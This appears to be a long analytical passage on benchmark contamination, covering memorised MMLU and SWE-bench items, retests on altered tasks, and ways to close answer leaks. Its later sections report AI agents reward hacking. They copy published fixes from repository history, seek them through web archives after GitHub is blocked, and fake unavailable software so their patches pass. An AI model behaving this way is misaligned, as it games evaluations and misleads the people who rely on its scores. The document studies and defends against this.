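Such strict matching rarely gives false alarms, but it gave some on WinoGrande, whose sentences come in pairs that differ by one word. A model that sees one sentence can therefore write the other. Each of the four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of the benchmark, and Qin and colleagues say these matches are not evidence of a leak.

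The method misses far more than it wrongly flags. HumanEval+ has the same 164 exercises as HumanEval, with more tests and differently written reference solutions. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but matched the reference solution for only 6.1%, so the strict rule missed nearly all of them. On MMLU, the researchers let the models write only 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) after each question, which may be too few for a long law question. A model that has learned a paraphrase won't match the original text either.

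The four MMLU percentages measure different things. The 29.1% and 13.8% are shares of questions that researchers found on the web. The 72.5% includes a lot of ordinary guessing. Only the 6.9% is strong evidence of memorisation, but it applies to one model and is probably too low.

### What recall was worth on MMLU

To estimate how much the leaks contributed, Qin and colleagues calculate what they call an Anti-Hack score. They mark every reproduced item wrong and leave the total number of items unchanged:

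Anti-Hack score = (right answers − right answers on reproduced items)/all items.

ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17 to 68.55, which moves it from first of the four models to last. The other three lose between 1.3 and 5.0 points. Four benchmarks (HumanEval, OpenBookQA, GSM8K and GPQA) account for about 14 of the 16.6 points ERNIE loses.

The adjustment doesn't correct for any leak that the strict matching missed. For example, ERNIE's score falls from 100 to 3.66 on HumanEval but only from 84.76 to 78.66 on HumanEval+, even though the two benchmarks use the same questions.

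It can also subtract too much. The averages include the deductions for WinoGrande, which make up about a third of the small loss for DeepSeek's model. More importantly, a model gets no credit for questions it could have answered without having seen them. The published figures are enough to calculate ERNIE's accuracy separately for the reproduced items and the rest.

| Benchmark | Items reproduced | Score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on reproduced items | Accuracy on the rest |
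|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.9% | 86.9% | 80.6% | about 92% | about 87% |
| GPQA | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | about 76% | about 50% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 92% | about 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 99% | about 97% |

On MMLU, ERNIE correctly answered about 86.5% of the questions it did not reproduce, compared with 86.9% overall. If the reproduced questions are no easier or harder than the rest, remembering them raised its score by about 0.4 points, while the Anti-Hack score deducts 6.4. The deduction also moves ERNIE from first to last on MMLU alone. If each model were scored only on the questions it did not reproduce, ERNIE would still be first, about two points ahead of MiMo.

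Recall helped far more on GPQA, where the questions are much harder. ERNIE got 76% of the reproduced questions right and 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test, so ERNIE's lead of about eight points seems to come from the leak.

These estimates of the benefit could be too low, because some of the "other" questions have probably leaked as well, which would raise the baseline accuracy. For the detected leaks, 0.4 points is a reasonable low estimate of the benefit to ERNIE on MMLU, and 6.4 is the maximum.

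Li and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023, using more than 20 models. Accuracy on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, was up to 14% higher on questions they had found online, but they saw no consistent advantage on MMLU. Their models were older and mostly small, and larger ones seemed to benefit more from leaked questions on some benchmarks. The questions they found online may also have been harder than the others, which would hide a benefit.

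Reddy and Karmakar estimate a gain of four points for MMLU, but they didn't measure it. They multiplied an accuracy of 0.74 by the share of questions flagged (13.8%) and by a fixed factor of 0.4. With a factor of 0.1, the estimate would be one point.

### Signs that models remember SWE-bench

A model that has memorised a bug fix is harder to catch. Many SWE-bench repairs are so short that an able model may write the same lines as the human programmer. It may also remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. (An agent that finds the fix in the project's files during the test is a separate problem, since it doesn't need to remember anything.)

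In 2025 Liang and colleagues gave models only the text of an issue, without access to the project, and asked them to name the file that needed repair. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, reports that the models were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, and up to 53% on projects outside the benchmark. The difference suggests that the models were already familiar with material in the benchmark, but perhaps only with the projects. Django, for example, is one of the best-known Python projects, so a model could have learned where its login code is without having seen a particular issue or its fix.

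In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI tested whether models had seen the fixes themselves. It gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests for every item in SWE-bench Verified and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns per item to draw out details and could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed. Another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not supplied the answer itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

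The clearest example is django-11099, a bug that let Django accept usernames ending with a line break. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z` in two regular expressions. Given only the item's number, which gives no hint of the bug or its fix, Gemini 3 Flash described the bug and wrote the fix with the right file and line numbers.

In django-11451, the login code searched the database even when there was no username. Given the item's number and part of the issue's title, GPT-5.2 produced the two lines that the human programmer had added. Those lines also check for a missing password, which the title doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 put them too early, before the code that looks for the username under another name, so its version would reject some valid users, although OpenAI calls it the exact gold patch.

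The evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 has seen the answers is weaker. It reproduced word for word a comment and four lines of code that the gold patch for an Astropy item deletes. Those lines were in the project before the fix, so the model could have learned them from an ordinary copy of Astropy.

Song later tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on these three items five times each, in separate sessions. For each Django item, the model wrote the same patch every time, and the patches passed the tests even though it wrote them without being shown the project's code. For the Astropy item, it reasoned through the problem and wrote five different patches. Song's study covers only nine items, and identical answers are weak evidence when a repair is one or two lines long, but the results fit the difference between OpenAI's examples.

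OpenAI concludes that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. It does not report how many of the 500 items each model remembered, or how much any score would fall if those items were removed. Using the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

A model's output can also reveal knowledge of the hidden tests. Qin and colleagues looked for this on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four voice ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving tasks normally, it mentioned such unstated rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts,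 and some of the rules may be standard in their field, so the difference between the two models is more informative than either number.

### What recall was worth on SWE-bench

Wu and colleagues estimate the effect on scores with BenchChecker, a two-stage method published in October 2026. It needs only a model's written answers, the public history of each project and the date when the model's training data ends.

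The first stage tests whether the training data included the project. The program looks for words that recur in the project but are rare elsewhere and hard to predict from the code before them. It shows the model the preceding code and counts how often the model supplies the right word. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed with probability *P*₀, the chance of at least *k* successes in *n* attempts is

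*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *P*₀ⁱ (1 − *P*₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*.

With *P*₀ = 0.1, for instance, 12 or more successes in 50 attempts would happen by luck only about 0.3% of the time.

The second stage checks whether the fix was still in the project's code when the training data ended. BenchChecker compares the gold patch with that version of the code and, if the result is unclear, runs the item's tests. An item counts as contaminated if it meets the conditions of both stages. On three open models with known training data, BenchChecker caught about 98% of the contaminated items in SWE-bench Verified and wrongly flagged no more than about 10% of the clean ones.

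All the closed models that Wu and colleagues examined passed the first stage for every project, so the result for each item depends only on the second stage, which doesn't query the model. BenchChecker shows that a model very probably had the chance to see a fix, but not that it remembers the fix.

Removing the contaminated items left 174 of the 500 for most of the top ten entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in October 2025. All ten scored lower on the remaining items. The largest relative drop was 11.8%, for the agent OpenHands running Claude 4 Sonnet, which fell 8.3 points, from 70.4% (352 of 500) to 62.1% (108 of 174).

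Part of the fall is due to the remaining items being harder, not to memorization. Repairs estimated to take one to four hours make up 8.4% of the full set but 14.4% of the remaining 174. The last column of the table corrects for this by weighting each band of repair time as in the full set.

| Entry | All 500 items | Items not flagged | Not flagged, same mix of repair times |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
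| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% |

After this correction, the top ten entries lose between one and five points. Recall may not explain all of that drop. Most of the fixes are older than the models' training data, so an item usually goes unflagged because someone later removed or rewrote the repaired code. Code that needs rewriting may also be harder to repair. With only 174 items, chance could easily move a score by three or four points.

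Other errors would make the estimate too low. BenchChecker doesn't look for leaks through issue pages, discussions or release notes, so a model may have seen the fixes for some of the "clean" items as well.

Wu and colleagues also report that the problem is shrinking. GPT-4, released in 2023, lost 42.5% of its score, and the best entry of 2025 lost 5.2%. Most of this decline appears because the losses are given as a share of each model's score, and scores have risen. In points, GPT-4 lost 9.5, GPT-4o 13.9 and GPT-5 7.4.

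Remembered fixes probably added only a few points to the scores of 2025 models that got between 70% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified. This estimate doesn't carry over directly to the 95% that Claude Fable 5 reached in 2026, because a score that high requires passing most of the 82 flawed items, where recall helps most.

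## Retesting with new or altered items

Testers can also estimate how much memorization raises a score by giving the model items it can't have seen. If the original score reflects ability, the model should do about as well on new items of equal difficulty. A retest doesn't require access to the training data. It also comes closer than a search for leaks to measuring how much the leaks helped, because a model that saw the old items but gained nothing from them shouldn't score lower on the new ones.

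### Three ways to get unseen items

The most thorough method is to write an entirely new version of the test. For MMLU, this would mean new exam questions in the same style and the same 57 subjects. This is expensive because someone has to write and check every question.

Altering existing items takes less work than writing new ones. In the MMLU question about daps, yaps and baps, 42 baps equal 40 daps. Changing 42 to 63 makes the answer 60 daps, and the arithmetic is no harder. If the tester keeps 40 as an option, a model that chooses it may well be remembering the original, while one that chooses another wrong option has probably made an arithmetic mistake. This works less well for plain facts, such as the number of chromosomes in a human cell. The answer is fixed, so the tester can only reword the question or change the wrong options.

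The third method is to collect items that appeared after the model's training data ended. It suits SWE-bench because people report new bugs on GitHub every day. But a model that comes out a year later may have been trained on all of them.

All three methods need many items. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on both the old test and the new one. With 100 items in each test, chance alone can produce a gap of 11 points between the two scores. With 500 items in each, that gap shrinks to about five points, and with 1,200 to about three.

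### Were the new items harder?

A lower score on new items doesn't prove that the model had memorized the old ones, because the new ones may be harder. Models did worse on the rebuilt ImageNet, for example, but kept their ranking, as would be expected if the new pictures were slightly harder.

Many new benchmarks are harder on purpose. *SWE-Bench ProMax* has 170 refactoring tasks in seven programming languages, and its designers removed any that were too simple. The average task requires changing 261.6 lines in 11.4 files, compared with 14.3 lines for SWE-bench Verified. The best model resolved 41.2% of the tasks, but their size could explain the whole difference between that score and its score on Verified.

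A model may score lower on a new test because the test is harder or because the model had memorized answers to the old one. Having people take both tests under the same conditions can help separate these explanations. If people do equally well on both, difficulty is unlikely to explain the model's lower score. This check is fairly cheap for school maths but expensive for MMLU, which would need experts in 57 subjects, or for software repairs that take engineers an hour each.

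The other way is to compare the model with one known to be clean, such as a model whose training ended before the old test came out. Harder items should lower both models' scores, but only the suspect model can lose the benefit of memory. Suppose a clean model falls from 60% to 50% and a suspect model from 80% to 65%. By simple subtraction, ten points of the suspect model's drop would be due to difficulty and the other five to memory.

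Subtraction is too crude, however, because the same increase in difficulty lowers scores by different amounts depending on where they start. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, give a better comparison. The clean model's odds fell from 1.5 to 1, a cut of one third. The same cut would take the suspect model's odds from 4 to about 2.7, which corresponds to a score falling from 80% to about 73%. Its actual score of 65% is about eight points lower than expected from the added difficulty alone.

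Models that were not trained on the test items are hard to find for the older benchmarks. MMLU has been online since 2020, and most of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified were public before the training cutoff of any model that can do well on it.

### New school maths problems, and two successors to MMLU

GSM1k controls for difficulty better than any retest of MMLU. It is a new version of GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote about 1,200 new problems without help from language models, and the researchers matched them to the old ones on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people could solve them. The researchers also showed people four old problems and one new one and asked which was new. People chose correctly about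 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and certain model families did worse on them at almost every size. Many of the leading models showed little or no drop, which is good evidence that the new problems weren't much harder, since harder problems should have lowered their scores too. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Memorisation therefore seems to explain part of the drop, but some models may have been trained on similar problems without being trained on the test itself.

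The score drops on MMLU's successors are larger but harder to interpret. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built *MMLU-CF* (2024) by collecting new multiple-choice questions from the web, rewording them and shuffling the options. In some questions they also replaced an option with "None of the other choices". They kept 10,000 questions secret and published another 10,000. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 73.4% on the secret questions, compared with about 88% on MMLU.

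Memorization probably accounts for only a small part of this gap of about 15 points. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced far more of MMLU from memory than the three models tested alongside it, and its detected leaks raised its score by at most 6.4 points. The new questions come from different sources, so they may test more obscure facts. Adding the option "None of the other choices" also makes a question harder, because the other choices may all be wrong. Without human results on both tests, it is impossible to say how much each change contributed.

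MMLU-CF will be more useful for detecting future leaks. Its two halves come from the same process, so they should be equally difficult. If a later model scores much higher on the published half than on the secret half, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap.

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) has more than 12,000 questions, most with ten options instead of four. Models scored 16 to 33 points lower than on MMLU, with GPT-4o falling from 88.7% to 72.6%. The drop doesn't cleanly measure memorization, because more than half of the questions come from MMLU itself. The designers also removed questions that more than four of eight models had answered correctly, which lowers scores whether or not a model was trained on the test.

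The extra options also lower scores by making lucky guesses rarer. A model that scores 50% on MMLU by knowing some answers and guessing the rest at random must know about a third of the answers. With ten options instead of four, it would score 40%. For GPT-4o, fewer lucky guesses account for only about two of the 16 points lost. The rest must come from harder questions, more tempting wrong options and perhaps less help from memorized answers.

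Extra options also make leaks harder to detect. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE reproduced 6.9% of MMLU but only 0.4% of MMLU-Pro. A match had to include every option, so reproducing a question with only its original four options would not count as a match for the MMLU-Pro version.

### SWE-bench Pro and private code

Scale Labs chose the projects in SWE-bench Pro to try to keep its items out of training data. The benchmark has 1,865 items from 41 repositories, in three sets. The 731 public items come from open-source projects with copyleft licences, such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to release it on the same terms. Scale Labs expects this to discourage companies from training closed models on the code. Another 276 items come from private code that Scale Labs obtained through partnerships with 18 startups. The remaining 858 come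 from other copyleft projects, and Scale Labs holds them back for later checks.

The licence is only a legal deterrent. Anyone can still download the public projects, and a web crawler may collect their code without checking the licence. The private code is much better protected because it isn't on the public web.

Scale Labs compared two models on the public and private sets. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%, and GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9%. If the items were independent, each drop would have a margin of error of about five points, so GPT-5's 8.2-point drop is probably real, while Claude's 4.9-point drop could be due to chance. The true margins are wider, because the private items come from only 18 codebases and items from the same codebase tend to be hard or easy together.

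Scale Labs considers the private scores a more realistic measure of how well models handle unfamiliar code, but it also calls the private set harder. Scores on the public set varied widely by repository, with every model resolving less than 10% of the items in some and certain models resolving more than half in others. A private set with a few more difficult codebases could therefore produce the same drops even if no model had seen any of the public items.

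The top models of the time scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified and about 23% on SWE-bench Pro. This much larger drop is even weaker evidence of memorization, because Pro's gold patches average 107.4 lines, more than seven times as many as Verified's. OpenAI also later found that about 30% of Pro's public items were broken.

Other tests on private code have given very different results. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a test built from 65 of the data company's own merged pull requests. Almost all come from a repository with 17 million lines of non-test code, mostly in Java and C++. In Snowflake's harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts, which is an easier standard than solving them in a single attempt. A model with a 64% chance of solving each task on any attempt would solve about 95% of the tasks at least once in three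 independent attempts.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) found a much lower success rate on private code from other companies. Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score, 38.8%, compared with its 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro. The test has only ten tasks, on subjects like billing, tax and moving customers between systems, so two or three unusually hard ones could lower the scores a lot. Both companies used code that models are unlikely to have seen, so the gap between their results must come mostly from differences in the tasks, the harnesses and the number of attempts allowed.

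### Bugs newer than the model

Benchmarks with dated items don't need private code. SWE-rebench keeps adding recent GitHub tasks, so a reader can compare models on tasks that appeared after their training. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, which began with 1,319 tasks from issues posted in 93 repositories since the start of 2024.

The best combination in the first SWE-bench-Live results, the agent OpenHands running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resolved 19.25% of the tasks, compared with 43.2% of Verified in the same set-up. Screening could account for a gap of this size without any memorization. People had screened Verified, whereas an automatic process built SWE-bench-Live, and GPT-4o scored about twice as high on Verified as on the full SWE-bench with the same agent.

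SWE-bench-Live includes some tasks from projects that are also in the original SWE-bench and others from different projects, all put through the same process. The same agent resolved about 23% of the tasks from the original projects and about 19% of the others. If the two groups are equally hard, familiarity with the well-known projects accounts for the difference of about four percentage points.

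Comparing models with different training cutoffs can also help control for difficulty. Suppose one model's training data ends in January and another's in July. If the newer model leads by 5 points on bugs fixed from August onwards but by 12 points on bugs fixed from February to June, the extra 7 points suggest that it had seen some of the earlier fixes. Difficulty can't easily explain them, because both models attempted the same tasks in each period. This comparison works only if the dates are those of the fixes, not the first bug reports, and if developers disclose when their training data ends.

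### DeepSWE and MaxxBench

Even a recent GitHub task has a published solution, which may enter the next model's training data. Datacurve built DeepSWE to avoid this. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks in 91 active open-source repositories and five programming languages. People wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so later versions of the code don't contain them. Agents have no internet access during the test. A hand-written program checks what the new code does without requiring a particular implementation, which should avoid faults like the unstated function name in the Pylint item.

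This protects DeepSWE against accidental leaks, but not against developers who tune their models to it. A November 2026 report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, lists six leading models' scores on DeepSWE and other tests of coding and computer use.

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | SWE Marathon v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Program Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
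| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.0 | 40.0 | 42.3 | 29.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.5 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.2 | 46.3 | 66.4 | 65.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4 | 45.6 | 57.9 | 53.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 66.9 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 19.0 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranks first on DeepSWE but last or second to last on the other three benchmarks. This could be because its developer tuned it to DeepSWE, or because the benchmarks test different skills and the model is better at the ones DeepSWE tests.

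MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, addresses this question more directly. They changed the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Some changes are small, such as requiring lowercase filenames. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Lo and Lo found that such changes sharply reduced many agents' scores.

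In the same paper, Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models, using one harness for both versions of the tasks.

| Model | Original 89 tasks | Altered 89 tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Each model made four attempts at every original task and two at every altered one. If all the attempts were independent, each drop would have a margin of error of about eight points. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain either drop, but it could explain the difference between them. The scores leave out attempts for which the checking program returned no result. If such failures were more common on one version of the tasks, the true drops could be larger or smaller.

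Qin and colleagues suggest that leading models may be overfitting, which means learning the particular tasks in a benchmark instead of a skill that carries over to others. Added difficulty could also produce drops of this size. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept 82% of its original success rate and Kimi K3.1 Pro 81%. If every altered task were the original plus one new requirement, a model that missed the new requirement 18% or 19% of the time would show the whole drop without ever having seen DeepSWE. This is plausible because agents also omit requirements on the original tasks. *DeepSWE*, a talk by Shi (2026) on Datacurve's benchmark, lists such omissions among the behaviours that the tests expose. Some of the updated tests may also have new faults that reject correct work.

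On the other hand, the drop could understate the effect of memory. An altered task still has most of the original's code and much of its solution, so a model that remembers the original may have an advantage on both versions.

Unlike MMLU and SWE-bench, DeepSWE is new enough that many capable coding models finished training before it came out, so those models can serve as a control. If they also lost 13 to 16 points on the altered tasks, difficulty would be a better explanation than tuning or leaks. A loss of only two or three points would point to tuning or leaks instead. Qin and colleagues tested only two recent models, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

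Failed patches could also help show whether an agent has learned the original task. An agent that ignores the lowercase rule and uses exactly the original filenames probably has. One that gets the filenames right but breaks something else probably just found the task difficult. Zheng, Lin and colleagues report mistakes of the first kind in a test of code reasoning. When they changed the structure of problems, scores fell by 31.2% on average, and models often went back to the approach that suited the original problem. The new structures may have been harder, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why models returned to the old approach.

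Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker (2026) found similar evidence against Kimi K3.1 Pro on a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests, which its predecessor Kimi K3 never did. When they edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule. The edit didn't make the task longer, and the model only had to follow the edited file.

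Tuning or leaked tasks therefore probably caused part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 15.8-point drop on MaxxBench, though we can't tell how much from its behaviour on Terminal-Bench. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the only other sign of tuning is its uneven results across benchmarks, and one extra requirement per task could explain its entire 13.3-point drop.

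## Checking how the answers were reached

Testing on new items can't expose every misleading score, because some shortcuts work on new items too. On a multiple-choice test, the wording of the options may give the answer away. On SWE-bench, an agent may find the published fix during the test and copy it. Testers can look for these shortcuts by hiding part of the question, blocking access to outside sources, or reading the record of what the model did.

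### Answering without the question

In an options-only test, the model sees the four options of an MMLU question but not the question itself. If the options contained no clues to the answer, the model would score about 25%, so a clearly higher score means that they do.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran this test on four open models, including Llama 2, using MMLU and two other benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model beat a program that always picks the most common answer. The largest margin was 33 points, on HellaSwag, a test of common sense for which people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

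Memory of the test doesn't seem to explain these results. When the researchers gave the models the question with four blank options, which a model could answer well only by remembering the right letter, the models hardly beat the baseline. On MMLU, the models also did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four, so they were probably comparing the options. For example, if three options are odd numbers and one is even, a model may pick the even one.

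However, some of the success took real knowledge. The researchers asked Llama 2 to guess the missing question on a set of school science items, then to answer its own guess. They examined 43 cases in which it chose the right option and its guessed question made sense. In 42% of them, the guessed question had the same meaning as the original. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, therefore asks the model to guess the question as well as the answer, and has a second model judge how close the guessed question is to the original.

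In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not trained on. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. The additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, seem to have added clues to the right answer, perhaps because their style differs from that of the right answers.

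The formula for guessing gives a rough estimate of how much these clues could matter. If they raise the success rate of a guess from 25% to 39%, the estimated share of questions answered without guessing falls from about 87% to 84% for a model that scores 90% on MMLU, and from about 33% to 18% for a model that scores 50%. For GPT-4o, which scores 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, the share would be about 54%, compared with 70% if it could only guess blindly.

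These corrections assume that a model uses the clues whenever it doesn't know the answer, and that the clues work equally well on every question. Either assumption may be wrong. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that reasoning models do surprisingly well without the question, but that models do much better on MMLU with it, so clues can't be the main source of their MMLU scores. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, some models scored about the same with and without the question, so their scores there may mostly reflect the use of clues.

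### Asking for a written answer

A tester can remove the clues by removing the answer options. In a method that Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, the model sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model then checks whether that answer means the same thing as the correct option from the original test. It can do this without solving the problem itself.

To check the method, Chandak and colleagues first used competition maths problems, whose written answers a program can reliably check. A small matching model's agreement with that program was 0.97 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Multiple-choice scoring reached only 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems that the tested model got wrong in writing. For MMLU-Pro and GPQA, people graded the written answers, and the best matching models agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each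 other.

Written answers also changed the rankings. On MMLU-Pro, some open models, such as Gemma-3 27B, fell considerably, while several of OpenAI's models rose. On the hardest part of GPQA, scores dropped by more than 20%.

Such a drop measures more than shortcuts. Answer options also show how specific the answer should be and can remind a model of something it knows, and ruling out three wrong ones can take real knowledge. The drop is still relevant to the firm that wants a contract reviewer, because nobody will give the model four possible readings of a clause to choose from.

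Many questions don't work without their options, though. "Which of the following is true?" has no single answer without the list. When Chandak and colleagues removed questions that were too vague or had several right answers, fewer than half were left, and a larger share of those were in science and technology. A tester should therefore compare the two formats on the same remaining questions, and may have few left in subjects like law. The study also didn't test whether a model could get credit for a vague answer or for several answers at once. The researchers suggest publishing multiple-choice scores alongside the written ones, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only on the written ones. Answer matching cost no more overall than multiple choice, since models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider.

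*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple choice remained a good guide to performance if the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. A tester can therefore keep the multiple-choice format by showing the options only after the model has finished reasoning about the question.

### Finding the fix during the test

Every SWE-bench bug already has a public fix, and an agent may be able to find that fix while it works, even if it hasn't memorized the fix during training. The agent's copy of the project may include later changes, and the fixed code is on the web.

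In May 2026 Poolside, a company that trains coding models, described how it found a model copying existing fixes during one of its own training runs. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that the model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team was suspicious because its other benchmarks showed no such jump. It found that the test environments still contained the projects' later history, including the fixes, and that the model had learned to look there. The run used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and copying earned a reward because a copied patch passes the tests as well as an original one.

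Removing the leftover history closed only the easiest route to the answers. Agents then looked for the projects on GitHub, and when the team blocked GitHub, they tried web archives and the sites that distribute software packages. Some of these attempts failed. Adams and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' agents.

Cursor, which sells a coding tool, measured how many points such lookups add. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an AI auditor that read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor wasn't told which attempts had passed. By its count, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of the successful attempts. Cursor then removed the project history, blocked most internet access and ran the test again, and the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

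The model could evidently have solved many of these tasks by itself. Retrieved fixes account for about 55 of the 87.1 points, but closing the routes lowered the score by only 14.1. If the whole loss came from tasks with retrieved fixes, the model still solved about three quarters of them. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a leading model they don't name. It had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved 237 of those (68%) again after they blocked GitHub. Some of the other 114 might have failed on a second attempt even with GitHub available.

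OpenAI's audit implies a ceiling of roughly 76% for SWE-bench Pro. The open score of 87.1% is about 11 points above that ceiling, while the closed score is below it. Part of the 14-point loss therefore probably comes from unfair items that the model could pass only by copying, rather than from bugs it couldn't repair.

The loss varied widely between models. SWE-bench Multilingual, the other test in the table, uses the same format with other programming languages.

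| Model | Drop on SWE-bench Pro | Drop on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 20.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest effort | 14.1 points | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | not listed | 3.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1 point | under 1 point |

Jain concludes that newer models look up fixes far more often than older ones, though the GPT models don't show the same increase. Attempts to do so also became more common when Cursor's prompt told the agent to keep working without stopping, so these figures depend on Cursor's set-up as much as on the models.

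Cursor has a commercial interest in this comparison. It competes with some of the developers whose models it tested, and the article recommends tests on private code, naming the company's own CursorBench. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, so the company is less likely to have designed the comparison to flatter itself. Amazon researchers Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) looked only at leftover history and also found an effect. They report in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that it had raised the affected models' SWE-bench Pro scores by up to 6.9%.

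Scale Labs had the same problem with a related benchmark, *SWE Atlas*. Leading models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started to look up later versions of the code, so in July 2026 Scale Labs changed the tasks in the test-writing part. Because the same update doubled the number of steps that newer models could take, comparing scores from before and after July can't isolate the effect of the lookups.

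NIST, the US standards agency, notes that users had caught agents reading a project's later history in SWE-bench Verified too. The SWE-bench team has since removed that history from its environments, but Cursor was still using older copies when it ran its tests. The version of the environments therefore matters when interpreting a Verified score. However, the possibility of a leak doesn't prove that a model used it. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) examined nine benchmark set-ups and found that many were open to leaks, but it confirmed fewer actual cases.

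### Closing the routes, and what it costs

Deleting later changes from a project's history takes little effort and should be routine. Cursor deleted the earlier changes too, which is simpler. But engineers often read earlier changes to find out why a line of code exists, so deleting them removes a legitimate tool.

Limiting internet access blocks more ways to look up fixes, but testers have to decide how strict to be. Cursor let agents download packages from approved sites. Poolside's agents had searched sites of this kind for fixes, so Cursor's closed scores may still include some lookups. Dan and colleagues let the agent connect only to the model while it worked. Everything else the agent needs must then be in place beforehand, which isn't always practical. *SWE Atlas* (2026), the research paper on Scale's test, reports that its software needed internet access to run some agents. *Yet Even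 Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web access but acknowledges that some bug reports contain links or images that the model then can't open.

Blocking one shortcut can also lead an agent to another. Without internet access, a few agents in Dan and colleagues' tests made fake versions of software they couldn't download. Their solutions passed in the agents' own workspaces but failed when the researchers applied the patches to a clean copy of the project. Weak scoring software can be an even bigger problem. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that a program from the University of California, Berkeley, scored close to 100% on several agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. Scoring in a clean copy removes some of these weaknesses and takes little extra effort.

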